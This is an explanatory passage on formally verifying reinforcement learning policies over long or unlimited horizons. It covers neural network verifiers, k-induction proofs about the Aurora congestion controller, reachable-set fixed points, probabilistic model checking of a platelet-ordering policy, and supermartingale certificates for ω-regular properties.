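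They use two parameters. B is an upper bound on the expected time before a run settles into its permanent behaviour, whatever the policy and starting state, and p is a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities. For each action in each state, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, reaching a goal takes B/ε² samples and visiting it infinitely often takes

1/p + B/ε².

With B = 100, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.000001, the first term, 1/p, is 1 million and the second is 40,000, so adding the recurrence requirement multiplies the data needed by about 26. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term.

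Knowing B is not enough. Suppose the robot is in a room that it can never leave. In one version, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of taking it past the charger, after which it goes back to where it was. In the other, it never passes the charger. The robot's permanent behaviour starts immediately in both versions, so B is small. But the robot charges infinitely often in the first and never in the second, and the learner needs on the order of a million samples to distinguish them.

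Other parameters can restore PAC guarantees. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, use the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average time to reach the goal among runs that reach it. A 2019 algorithm that Yang and colleagues discuss takes a time budget instead and returns a policy and whatever error bound it can prove. That bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

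The owner could also choose a weaker requirement, such as "Visit the charger at least once in every 200 steps, for the next 10,000 steps." This requirement has a finite horizon, so a PAC algorithm can learn it without knowing p. If the owner removes the 10,000-step limit, it is still a safety requirement but is no longer PAC-learnable.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst case, so learning may still succeed in a particular warehouse. If each door in the lobby opened half the time, ten pushes would almost certainly be enough to find the charging room. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL requirements have worked well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. An owner who relies on such structure is assuming something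 about the warehouse that the training data cannot fully confirm.

The theorem also applies only when the learner has to discover the environment from samples. If a designer has the full model of a finite environment, a program can compute a policy with the highest satisfaction probability in time polynomial in the size of the product. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the states from which some policy satisfies a requirement with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. In the lobby, a designer could identify the correct policy from a floor plan showing where each door leads, without any samples, and the same policy would be correct for every p above zero.

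## How can a trained policy be verified over an unlimited number of steps?

Samples alone cannot guarantee how a policy behaves over an unlimited number of steps. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so an engineer can calculate what the policy would do in states that did not occur in training. With a model of the environment, they can also calculate which states those actions lead to. Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they give a proof or a probability, how strong the guarantee is, and whether they cover a single decision or a whole run. The tools for single decisions are the most mature, and many methods for whole runs build on them.

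### Verifying a single decision

To verify a single decision, the engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. For the warehouse robot, the inputs might be all sensor readings with an obstacle less than 20 cm ahead, and the forbidden outputs might be those where "forward" has the highest score. Like the solver in the Turtlebot study, the verifier either finds an input in the set that produces a forbidden output or proves that none exists.

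Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network controls a robot. Its only input, x, is between −1 and 1 and indicates how far an obstacle is to the left or right. Its two hidden neurons output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which the network adds to get y. The robot drives forward if y is above 1.5.

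An exact search works through cases defined by which neurons are active, meaning their output is above 0. Once this pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input gives a forbidden output. Here y is x when the first neuron is active and −x when the second is. Since y never exceeds 1, the robot never drives forward.

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, which for 48 neurons is about 281 trillion. Solvers can often rule out large groups of patterns at once, but the verification problem is NP-hard. ReLU networks can imitate logic circuits, so a method that was fast for every network could also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

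Bound propagation is quicker. It calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In the example, both hidden neurons output values between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for y is 0 to 2. This range is an over-approximation, because it includes every possible value but also some impossible ones (the two neurons can't both output 1). Since it extends above 1.5, it does not prove that the robot never drives forward. If the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0, one neuron is always 0 in each half, and both halves give a range of 0 to 1. Splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough is called branch and bound. In the worst case, it needs exponentially many splits.

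A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Exact search is both sound and complete, while bound propagation is sound but becomes complete only when combined with exhaustive splitting. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, bound-propagation tools consistently outperformed exact solvers on reinforcement learning policies as the number of properties grew.

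Some tools look for the whole set of inputs that lead to a forbidden action, which helps engineers decide where a policy needs more training. Finding this unsafe set is even harder. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method found about the same share in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

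Bound propagation can also guide training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Orca, a learned program that limits how much data a computer has in transit over the internet. A yes-or-no verdict gives little guidance when most policies fail, so *C3* rewarded the network for bringing its calculated output range closer to the permitted one. When the network was trained on a property about performance, its 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% shorter than Orca's, with comparable bandwidth use. The resulting certificates cover large parts of the input space, but only one decision at a time.

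### Why correct decisions can still lead to a crash

A policy can follow a sensible rule at every step and still crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 34 metres per second behind another that holds a steady 28, and the rear car can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. A verifier has proved that the rear car's network always brakes when the gap is below 10 metres. But the gap shrinks by 18 metres before the rear car slows to 28, so if the network starts to brake at 10 metres, the car hits the one in front while still going 4 metres per second faster.

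With a better rule, checking single decisions can prove that the car is safe over an unlimited number of steps. If v is the difference in speed, the car needs a gap of v²/2 metres to slow down in time. The safe set contains every state where the gap is larger than this by a small margin, which allows for the time between decisions. If the network always brakes when any other action would take the car out of this set, the set is an invariant, so a car that starts in it stays in it and never crashes.

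*Vancomycert* (2026) describes VerSAILLE, which works this way. An engineer first uses a proof assistant to show that a set of rules about permitted actions keeps the system safe indefinitely. The method then translates the rules into a property of single decisions, and any network that satisfies this property inherits the guarantee. Its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance. The difficulty is finding suitable rules, which for the car required knowing the physics of braking.

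### Unrolling the network

Another approach, called bounded model checking, puts several steps into one query. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) do this in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* with a tool called whiRL. The engineer specifies the possible initial states, the bad states and a transition relation, which lists the states that can follow each state, given the network's action and every possible response of the environment. The solver then looks for a sequence of k states that begins in an initial state, follows the transition relation and ends in a bad state.

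The query contains a copy of the network for each decision, so the worst-case number of patterns rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. For 48 neurons and five decisions, that is 2²⁴⁰. Bounded model checking is good at finding faults, but if it finds none within k steps, there could still be one at step k + 1.

Ordinary induction can cover all steps at once. If the initial states are safe and no safe state leads to a bad one, the system never reaches a bad state. But this argument can fail because of states that the policy never visits. Suppose the warehouse robot circles the aisles forever, and there is a ledge from which its policy would drive into the stairwell. No move leads to the ledge, so the robot is safe. The induction still fails, because the ledge is a safe state that leads to a bad one.

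A stronger form, k-induction, uses longer sequences. It requires two proofs:

1. Base case: starting from an initial state, the first k states are always safe.
2. Induction step: no sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads directly to a bad state.

If a run did reach a bad state, the base case means that at least k safe states would come before the first bad one, which the induction step rules out. For the robot, k = 2 is enough, because two safe states followed by the stairwell would have to include a move onto the ledge, and no such move exists. But if the policy could also make the robot wait on the ledge before driving off it, the induction step would fail for every k, and the engineer would need an invariant that excludes the ledge.

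A similar query can prove a liveness property, such as GF *charger*, where a good state is one in which the robot is at its charger. The solver searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, that include no good state. If no such sequence exists, every k consecutive states include a good one, so the run visits good states infinitely often. This result is stronger than GF *charger* because it also limits the gap between visits. The query therefore cannot prove the property for a policy whose gaps grow without limit. For a robot that returns to its charger every 200 steps, the query would need about 200 copies of the network.

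### Proofs about a congestion controller

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction to the whiRL tool and called the new version whiRL 2.0. It alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k until it finds a fault, completes a proof or runs out of time.

Their main example was Aurora, the program described earlier that controls how fast a computer sends data. Its network has 30 inputs, a hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and one output, which raises the sending rate when positive and lowers it when negative. The inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten decisions: how quickly delays are changing, how the current delay compares with the shortest seen so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate of arrival. At each step a new set of measurements replaces the oldest, so consecutive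 inputs share nine of their ten sets, which leaves the solver far fewer combinations to search.

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties of Aurora. If network conditions stay excellent, with short, steady delays and no lost data, Aurora always eventually raises its rate. This proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. If conditions stay poor, with data leaving at least twice as fast as it arrives, Aurora always eventually lowers its rate. This proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Both proofs cover all infinite runs from any starting state. They don't require a detailed model of the internet, because they allow any sequence of measurements within the stated ranges.

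Aurora can lower its rate when conditions are excellent, which violates a safety property. According to the liveness proof, Aurora raises its rate in at least one of any two consecutive decisions in these conditions, so it never lowers the rate twice in a row. But a large cut followed by a tiny increase, repeated forever, would also satisfy the liveness property. The researchers therefore used a bisection search, calling the solver at each step, to calculate a limit on the size of the cuts. Aurora can also fail to lower its rate immediately when conditions are poor, as Amir and colleagues show in their presentation of the work.

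They applied the tool to two other published systems. Pensieve chooses the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to computers.

| System | Property | Result | k | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions eventually lead to a higher rate | Proved | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | Poor conditions eventually lead to a lower rate | Proved | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
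| Pensieve | Poor conditions lead to a lower resolution before the download ends | Proved, for download times of 4 to 15 seconds per 4-second segment | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With no free resources and a queue of identical jobs, waiting is the preferred action | Always false | One decision | A few seconds |

An earlier search found individual inputs for which DeepRM failed to wait. The new proof shows that whenever the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the computers are.

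The researchers also trained several versions of Aurora until their average rewards were similar, but the versions still behaved differently on unusual inputs. Some failed to lower their sending rate only when the highest recent ratio of sending to arrival was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on how large the ratios were.

### Reachable sets that stop growing

The proofs about Aurora needed few steps because the properties concerned its reactions to steady conditions. A moving car's safety may depend on hundreds of successive decisions, and one query can't handle a copy of the network for each. Reachability analysis instead tracks a set of states one step at a time. It starts with the set of initial states, X₀, and calculates a set X₁ that contains every state the system can reach in one step. From X₁ it calculates X₂, and so on.

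Each set is an over-approximation, because the exact set usually has a complicated shape that the program must enclose in a simpler one. The errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose the true set is a square and each step only rotates it by 45°. If the program draws an upright box around the set after every step and uses that box as the starting set for the next, the sides of the box grow by a factor of about 1.41 each time. After ten steps they are 32 times too long, although the true set has not grown. *Vancomycert* attributes the finite horizons of two established tools, NNV and Verisig 2.0, to this accumulation of errors.

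Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, avoid a limit on the number of steps by checking whether the calculation has reached a fixed point. If X_k lies within the union of the earlier sets, further steps cannot add new states. The union is then an invariant, and if it contains no bad state, the policy is safe forever. If one of the sets does contain a bad state, the result is inconclusive, because the over-approximation may have added a state that the policy never reaches. The calculation may also never reach a fixed point.

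Whether verification succeeds depends on the shapes used to enclose the sets. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control example, the learned policy follows a car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Rectangles record the range of each car's position separately, not the gap between the cars, so they soon include collisions that cannot happen. Octagons do record the gap, but both cars keep moving down the road, so each set contains new positions and the analysis never reaches a fixed point. The researchers therefore designed a shape that records the gap and the speeds but not the positions.

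They trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 neurons (32 for the bouncing ball) and allowed 300 seconds for each proof.

| Task | Policies proved safe | Average step at which the fixed point appeared | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing (rectangles) | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 seconds |
| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 seconds |
| Cruise control with small sensor errors | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 seconds |
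| Pole balancing, 0.001 seconds per step | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 seconds |
| Pole balancing, 0.02 seconds per step | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 seconds |

In the first section's terms, these are sure guarantees, and they cover any sequence of sensor errors within the stated limits. The remaining policies may still be safe, since their proofs may have failed because of the time limit or the over-approximation. For pole balancing, the researchers removed the usual limits on the cart's position, so they proved that the pole stays up but not that the cart stays on its track.

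The method needs a person to choose a suitable shape for each task. Amir and colleagues point out that finding useful invariants automatically is undecidable in general, so no program can do it for every system.

### Calculating probabilities in a random environment

When the environment is random, it is often impossible to guarantee that a policy will always satisfy a property. If any action could make the robot slip into the stairwell, it is more useful to ask how likely the robot is to fall. Once the policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability that a run satisfies the property.

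For a safety property, it sets p(s) to 1 in every bad state and to 0 in every state from which no bad state is reachable. For each remaining state it uses the equation

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. For the fast warehouse robot, this is p = 0.001 + 0.999p, so p = 1. The equation gives the probability of ever falling without simulating a single step.

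For liveness properties, the model checker analyses the set of states that a run eventually settles into and keeps visiting. The probability of satisfying GF *charger* is the probability that this set includes the charger.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied probabilistic model checking to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets last about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The state records the day of the week, the number of units of each age and any pending order. Gross trained the policy, a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, using a penalty five times as large for a missing unit as for an expired one.

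The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the policy reaches only a small part of it. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC runs the network to find its action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The resulting Markov chain has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. COOL-MC runs the network only once in each state, so the number of neurons matters much less than it does for a solver that has to account for all possible inputs.

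The blood bank has a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps, which is 100 days at two steps per day. The probability of filling the storage completely, which risks waste, is 1.1%. About half of the shortages occur without warning, when a single day's demand uses up a stock that had never been below five units.

The best possible policy would have a probability of running out of about 3 in 10 billion. The trained policy is far from this, although it was trained to minimise the expected penalty, not this probability. The optimum may also depend on a simplification in the model, which excludes daily demand above 20 units. On Wednesdays, when demand averages 8 units, the original distribution would exceed 20 about once in 10,000 weeks. Excluding those days has little effect on a figure of 2.9%, but it could matter for one as small as 3 in 10 billion.

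Gross calculated the risk of a shortage for up to 400 steps and found that it kept rising. At the rate of the first 100 days, the probability of a shortage would be about 10% after a year and 66% after ten years. Like the fast robot's fall, a shortage that always remains possible will eventually happen, so limiting the risk over a stated period is more useful here than requiring that a shortage never happen.

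The same chain can reveal behaviour that tests would almost certainly miss. The policy takes about 400 million steps on average, or more than 500,000 years, to place its first order of 19 units. Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6 and, without retraining, recalculated the risk of running out. This changed the action in 11.8% of the states but lowered the risk only from 2.9% to 2.87%.

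These results are exact only for the model, which uses demand data from one region of the Netherlands. The method also requires a finite set of states small enough to list, so it does not directly apply to a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to continuous states and to policies that choose actions at random. They group similar states and calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action within each group. Assuming the worst case throughout gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. With three hours of computing, they could typically handle at most 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for cruise control and 6 for balancing a pendulum.

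The upper limits on the probability of failure can be very loose. For one set of starting positions of the ball, the limit was 63% using rectangles and zero using octagons. In cruise control, a finer grouping of states lowered the limit from 12% to 3.1% but increased the computing time from 52 to 152 minutes.

### How large a policy can these methods handle?

According to Eliyahu and colleagues, verifiers in 2021 could check a single decision by a network with at most tens of thousands of neurons. Proofs about whole runs have used much smaller networks, or environments with few reachable states.

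| Method | Hidden neurons in the policy | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-induction (Amir and colleagues) | 48 | Unlimited | Proof of safety or liveness |
| Reachable sets with a fixed point (Bacci and colleagues) | 64 to 128 | Unlimited | Proof of safety |
| Grouped states with probability ranges (Bacci and Parker) | 64 to 128 | 6 to 20 steps | Upper limit on the probability of failure |
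| Markov chain of the policy (Gross) | 768 | Up to 400 steps calculated, unlimited in principle | Exact probability in the model |

The number of neurons is only a rough guide to how hard a policy is to verify. Aurora has 48 neurons, and checking one of its properties took 4.5 hours while checking another took a few seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues note that systems such as Aurora are unusually convenient to verify because experts have already reduced their inputs to a few meaningful measurements. A policy that works from camera images has thousands of inputs, and it is much harder to describe which images could follow a given image.

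Only three of the tools and methods in the overview by Marzari and colleagues cover more than one step. The researchers also found no standard benchmarks for whole runs, so it is hard to tell whether one method is better than another or was only tested on an easier task. Each proof also applies to only one set of weights. Further training sometimes brought back faults that had disappeared from the Turtlebot policies, so an engineer who retrains a verified policy has to verify it again.

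## How can a certificate function prove a long-run property of a random system?

The methods in the previous section either followed a policy from state to state or put several steps into one query. A certificate makes both unnecessary. It is a function that assigns a number to each state, with conditions on how that number can change in a single step. If the conditions hold in every relevant state, a general theorem guarantees a property of the whole run, however long it lasts. Proving the property then requires finding a suitable function and checking that it meets the conditions.

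### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and chance

Control engineers have long used certificates for systems without randomness. A barrier function is a certificate of safety. It is at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every bad state, and no step takes it from 0 or below to above 0, so the system never reaches a bad state. In the previous section's example of a car following a slower one, v²/2 minus the gap is a barrier function, provided the policy always brakes in time. While the car brakes, v²/2 and the gap shrink by the same amount, so their difference does not change.

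A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. If a robot halves its distance to a dock at each step, the distance is a Lyapunov function.

Now suppose each step also has a random error of up to 0.1 cm in either direction. A robot 0.05 cm from the dock may be 0.125 cm away after the next step, so the distance no longer always falls. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* that a function generally cannot be made to fall at every step of a random system. Their certificates only have to fall on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is a supermartingale.

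### Arriving with certainty and staying safe

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches its charger with probability 0.5 at each step and then stays there. Let W be 2 when the robot is away from the charger and 0 when it is there. When the robot is away, the expected next value of W is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so W falls by 1 on average.

W starts at 2 and can never be negative, so the average falls cannot add up to more than 2. The robot therefore spends at most 2 steps away from the charger on average, and arrives with probability 1. In general, if W falls by at least ε on average at every step before arrival, the expected number of steps is at most the starting value of W divided by ε. The proof needs only a calculation about one step and a W that is never negative. If W could be negative, minus the distance travelled would count as a certificate for a robot driving away down an endless corridor,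 because it falls at every step.

The proof for safety uses Ville's inequality, under which a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at v has a probability of at most v/λ of ever reaching λ. If it reached λ more often, its expected value at that moment would be above v. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting rule: if a nonnegative function V is at least 1 in every bad state and does not rise on average in any other state, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 1 minus the starting value of V.

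In the earlier ramp example, the robot has a 10% chance of falling on the ramp and is safe forever at the bottom. V can be 0.1 at the top, 0 at the bottom and 1 in the stairwell, which proves that the robot stays safe with probability at least 0.9. On the slippery upper floor, every step has a 0.001 risk of a fall, so the robot is certain to fall eventually. V must satisfy V ≥ 0.001 + 0.999V there, which makes it at least 1, so the rule correctly gives no guarantee.

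Žikelić and colleagues use a reach-avoid supermartingale to prove that a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The supermartingale is a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 in every initial state and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average at the next step. For p = 0.99, V would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the robot could enter the stairwell, and the probability of such a rise is at most 1%. The robot cannot circle the aisles forever either, because V would then have to keep falling on average, and it cannot go below 0.

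This guarantee has no time limit, but it stops applying once the robot reaches the target, so a robot that reaches its charger safely may still drive into the stairwell afterwards.

### Certificates for every ω-regular property

GF *charger* requires the robot to keep returning to the charger, so W has to rise again whenever the robot leaves. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first supermartingale certificate that covers all ω-regular properties. It uses a Streett automaton, which has one or more pairs of state sets (A, B). The automaton accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. Deterministic Streett automata can express every ω-regular property, so the automaton makes no guesses and all the uncertainty in its product with the environment comes from chance.

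| Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| GF *charger* | All states | States at the charger |
| FG *charger* | States away from the charger | None |
| G not *stairs* | States after the robot has entered the stairwell | None |

For each pair, the proof needs a set of states I, a function W on I, and two positive constants ε and M. Together they form a Streett supermartingale if they satisfy these conditions, where s′ is the random next state:

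1. Every run starts in I, and from any state in I the next state is also in I with probability 1.
2. W(s) ≥ 0 for every s in I.
3. If s is in A but not in B, then E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) − ε.
4. If s is in B, then E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) + M.
5. If s is in neither A nor B, then E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s).

*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) writes the last three as a single inequality and treats the Büchi condition, which GF *charger* needs, as a special case.

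To see why the conditions are enough, suppose a run visits A infinitely often but B only finitely often. After the last visit to B, W never rises on average, and it falls by at least ε on average at infinitely many steps. W cannot go below 0, so such runs have probability zero. A run that keeps visiting B satisfies the pair, even though W can rise by up to M on average at each visit and then fall again. The exact proof uses the Robbins–Siegmund convergence theorem, which implies that, with probability 1, either the required falls have a finite sum or the permitted rises have an infinite one.

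Suppose the robot now leaves the charger after each visit and returns with probability 0.5 per step. The same W works with ε = 1 and M = 2. For G not *stairs*, W would have to fall at every step after the robot enters the stairwell, which is impossible. The set I must therefore exclude those states, so the safety part of the proof depends on an invariant.

A single certificate can also prove that at least one of two conditions holds almost surely, even when neither does on its own. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a process starts at 0 and then, with equal probability, either counts up through the positive integers or moves down through the odd negative ones. The requirement is that the number is even infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, but a certificate W that is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones proves that the whole requirement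 holds almost surely.

They also work through an example that fits the docking robot. The robot starts 100 cm from the dock, and each step halves its position and adds an error of up to 0.1 cm. It must never go more than 1 cm past the dock and must eventually stay within 1 cm of it. Let W be the position plus 1 while the robot is approaching, and 0 once the automaton has recorded its arrival. At a position x of at least 1, the expected next value of W is x/2 + 1, so W falls by x/2, which is at least 0.5. When the automaton records the arrival, W falls from at least 0.8 to 0. The invariant is that the position is always at least −0.2 and, after arrival, at most 0.9. The next position is then between −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 and 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the robot stays within these limits.

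Abate and colleagues automate the search by fixing the form of the solution, such as a linear function for each automaton state. A solver then looks for the coefficients of the certificate, the invariant and the control rule together. If the dynamics and the solution are polynomials of a known degree, the method finds a solution whenever one of that form exists. The most general version is practical only for small problems.

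These conditions prove that a property holds with probability 1. Two papers from 2025 extend the approach to lower probabilities. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* generalises the Streett conditions to give upper and lower bounds on the probability. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata and search for certificates automatically when polynomial inequalities can describe the system and its controller.

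### Training a network to be the certificate

For neural network policies, researchers often represent the certificate as a second network. Training this network does not prove that it is a valid certificate, so they combine the learner with a verifier. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), which builds on work by Žikelić and colleagues, starts from a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and then repeats three steps.

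1. The learner trains the certificate network to reduce violations of the reach-avoid conditions at sampled states. It also adjusts the policy.
2. The verifier covers the state space with a grid of small cells and checks the conditions in each cell.
3. If a cell fails, the verifier either splits it into smaller cells or, if it has found a real violation, returns the failed cells to the learner as counterexamples.

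The process ends when every cell passes. The verifier calculates the expected next value only at the centre of each cell, so it needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a function can change. The expected decrease at the centre must be large enough to cover the worst possible change within the cell. A function with a large Lipschitz constant therefore requires a very fine grid.

This means that proving high probabilities takes a lot of computation. To prove a probability of 99.9999%, an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of that function, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their examples, for a probability of 99.99%, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also found a way to calculate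 tighter Lipschitz constants for neural networks.

Their policies and certificates each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They tested probabilities from 80% to 99.9999%, with ten random seeds per setting. In the table, a method succeeds if at least eight of the ten seeds finished within 30 minutes. The four-dimensional system is an exception because they tested it only in preliminary runs.

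| Task | State dimensions | Highest probability proved without the two improvements | Highest probability proved with them | Average time for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
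| Triple integrator | 3 | At most 80% | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | None | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| Four-dimensional system | 4 | Not reported | 99.99%, for 5 of 10 seeds | Up to 90 minutes |

The number of dimensions is the main obstacle, because a grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the grid by checking its certificates with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. But according to Badings and colleagues, such solvers do not scale to large networks.

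Because the learner also changes the policy, the proof applies to the adjusted policy and may not hold for the original one. Badings and colleagues also started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, for between 10,000 and a million steps. The method worked for most of them, though not reliably for the pendulum. Policies trained for longer tended to take slightly more time to verify, which they suggest may be a sign of over-training to maximise reward.

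### Reading a certificate off the value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a function on states, the value function. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that if a policy almost surely satisfies an ω-regular property, its value function under a suitable reward can be turned directly into a Streett supermartingale.

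For GF *charger*, the reward is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the function

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is never negative, where V is now the value function. Away from the charger the immediate reward is 0, so V(s) = γE[V(s′)]. The expected next value is therefore V(s)/γ, which is higher than V(s) because the robot is, on average, one step closer to its reward. As V rises, W falls. At the charger W may rise, but never by more than 1/(1 − γ).

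If the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.5 per step and then stays there, the value function with γ = 0.99 is 100 at the charger and 98.02 elsewhere. So W is 0 at the charger and 1.98 elsewhere, and it falls by 0.99 on average with each step the robot takes from outside the charger. W is almost the same as the certificate constructed by hand above.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the policy already satisfies the property almost surely from every state in the invariant I. The theorem also assumes that the expected time to reach the rewarded states has an upper limit H across all the states where W has to fall. Without that limit, W might fall by smaller and smaller amounts in states further from the charger, so that no fixed ε would be a lower bound on the decrease. Someone also has to supply the invariant, and V must be the exact value function.

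Other Streett pairs need a more complicated reward. The agent must also earn 1 in any state from which it is certain never to visit A or B again, so the designer has to know which states those are, which Abate and colleagues consider generally unrealistic. Their second design gives a reward for B and a penalty for states in A but not in B, and applies the discount only at steps with a reward or penalty. It requires only the specification, but the reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 7 on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty. That limit depends on the policy and the environment, so the designer again has to choose a parameter without knowing the quantity that determines it.

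The researchers tested both designs in a 20 × 20 grid with walls and holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. They chose eight specifications, such as visiting two regions infinitely often without ever entering a hole. For each one they took one policy that satisfied it almost surely and one that did not, calculated the exact value functions by solving linear equations, and checked the certificate conditions in every reachable state. The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and invalid for the other eight. This matched the results from the probabilistic model checker PRISM, which computed satisfaction probabilities of 1 for the satisfying policies and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the others.

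These tests confirm the theorem in an environment where a model checker could already provide the answer. They do not show that the value network of a deep reinforcement learning agent is a valid certificate, because the network is only an approximation and a small error can hide the fall in W. Suppose a robot needs exactly 300 steps to reach its charger, where it stays. With γ = 0.99, its value at the start is 4.9, and the first step raises it by only 0.05. At 1,000 steps from the charger, a step raises the value by about 0.00004 on a scale that goes up to 100, so a network would have to be extremely accurate there.

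A candidate certificate must therefore still be checked in every state of the invariant. If it passes, the guarantee holds regardless of how the candidate was found, even if nobody has confirmed the theorem's assumptions. If it fails, the problem may lie in the policy or only in the approximation. Abate and colleagues leave open how to tell these cases apart and how to correct the errors. They also note that no existing method learns supermartingale certificates for general ω-regular properties from data.

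### Does every correct policy have a certificate?

A Streett supermartingale cannot exist if the expected waiting time is infinite, because it would bound that time by the finite value W/ε. In a finite environment, a policy that is certain to reach its target does so in finite expected time, but in an infinite environment the expected time can be infinite, so a policy can satisfy a property almost surely and still have no such certificate.

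Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues give the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. When the gambler is in debt, the casino uses a coin that favours the house. The gambler eventually goes into debt with probability 1, but the expected time until then is infinite. The gambler also ends up in debt forever with probability 1, but no earlier supermartingale certificate with ordinary numerical values can prove this.

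In their solution, the user finds an absorbing region J for each pair (A, B), from which the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. The user then proves that the run almost surely keeps reaching B or J. A run cannot alternate between J and A forever, because each time it enters J it has at least a fixed chance of never returning to A. In the casino example, the gambler is solvent in A and in debt in J. If the coin used for debtors wins 45% of the time, a gambler who is $1 in debt has an 82% chance of becoming solvent again, so each spell of debt has at least an 18% chance of being permanent.

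A certificate can be used to prove that the gambler reaches debt even if it doesn't fall on average. For example, the gambler's wealth plus 1 stays the same on average but has a 50% chance of falling by 1 at each toss, which is enough under an existing rule for proving almost-sure arrival.

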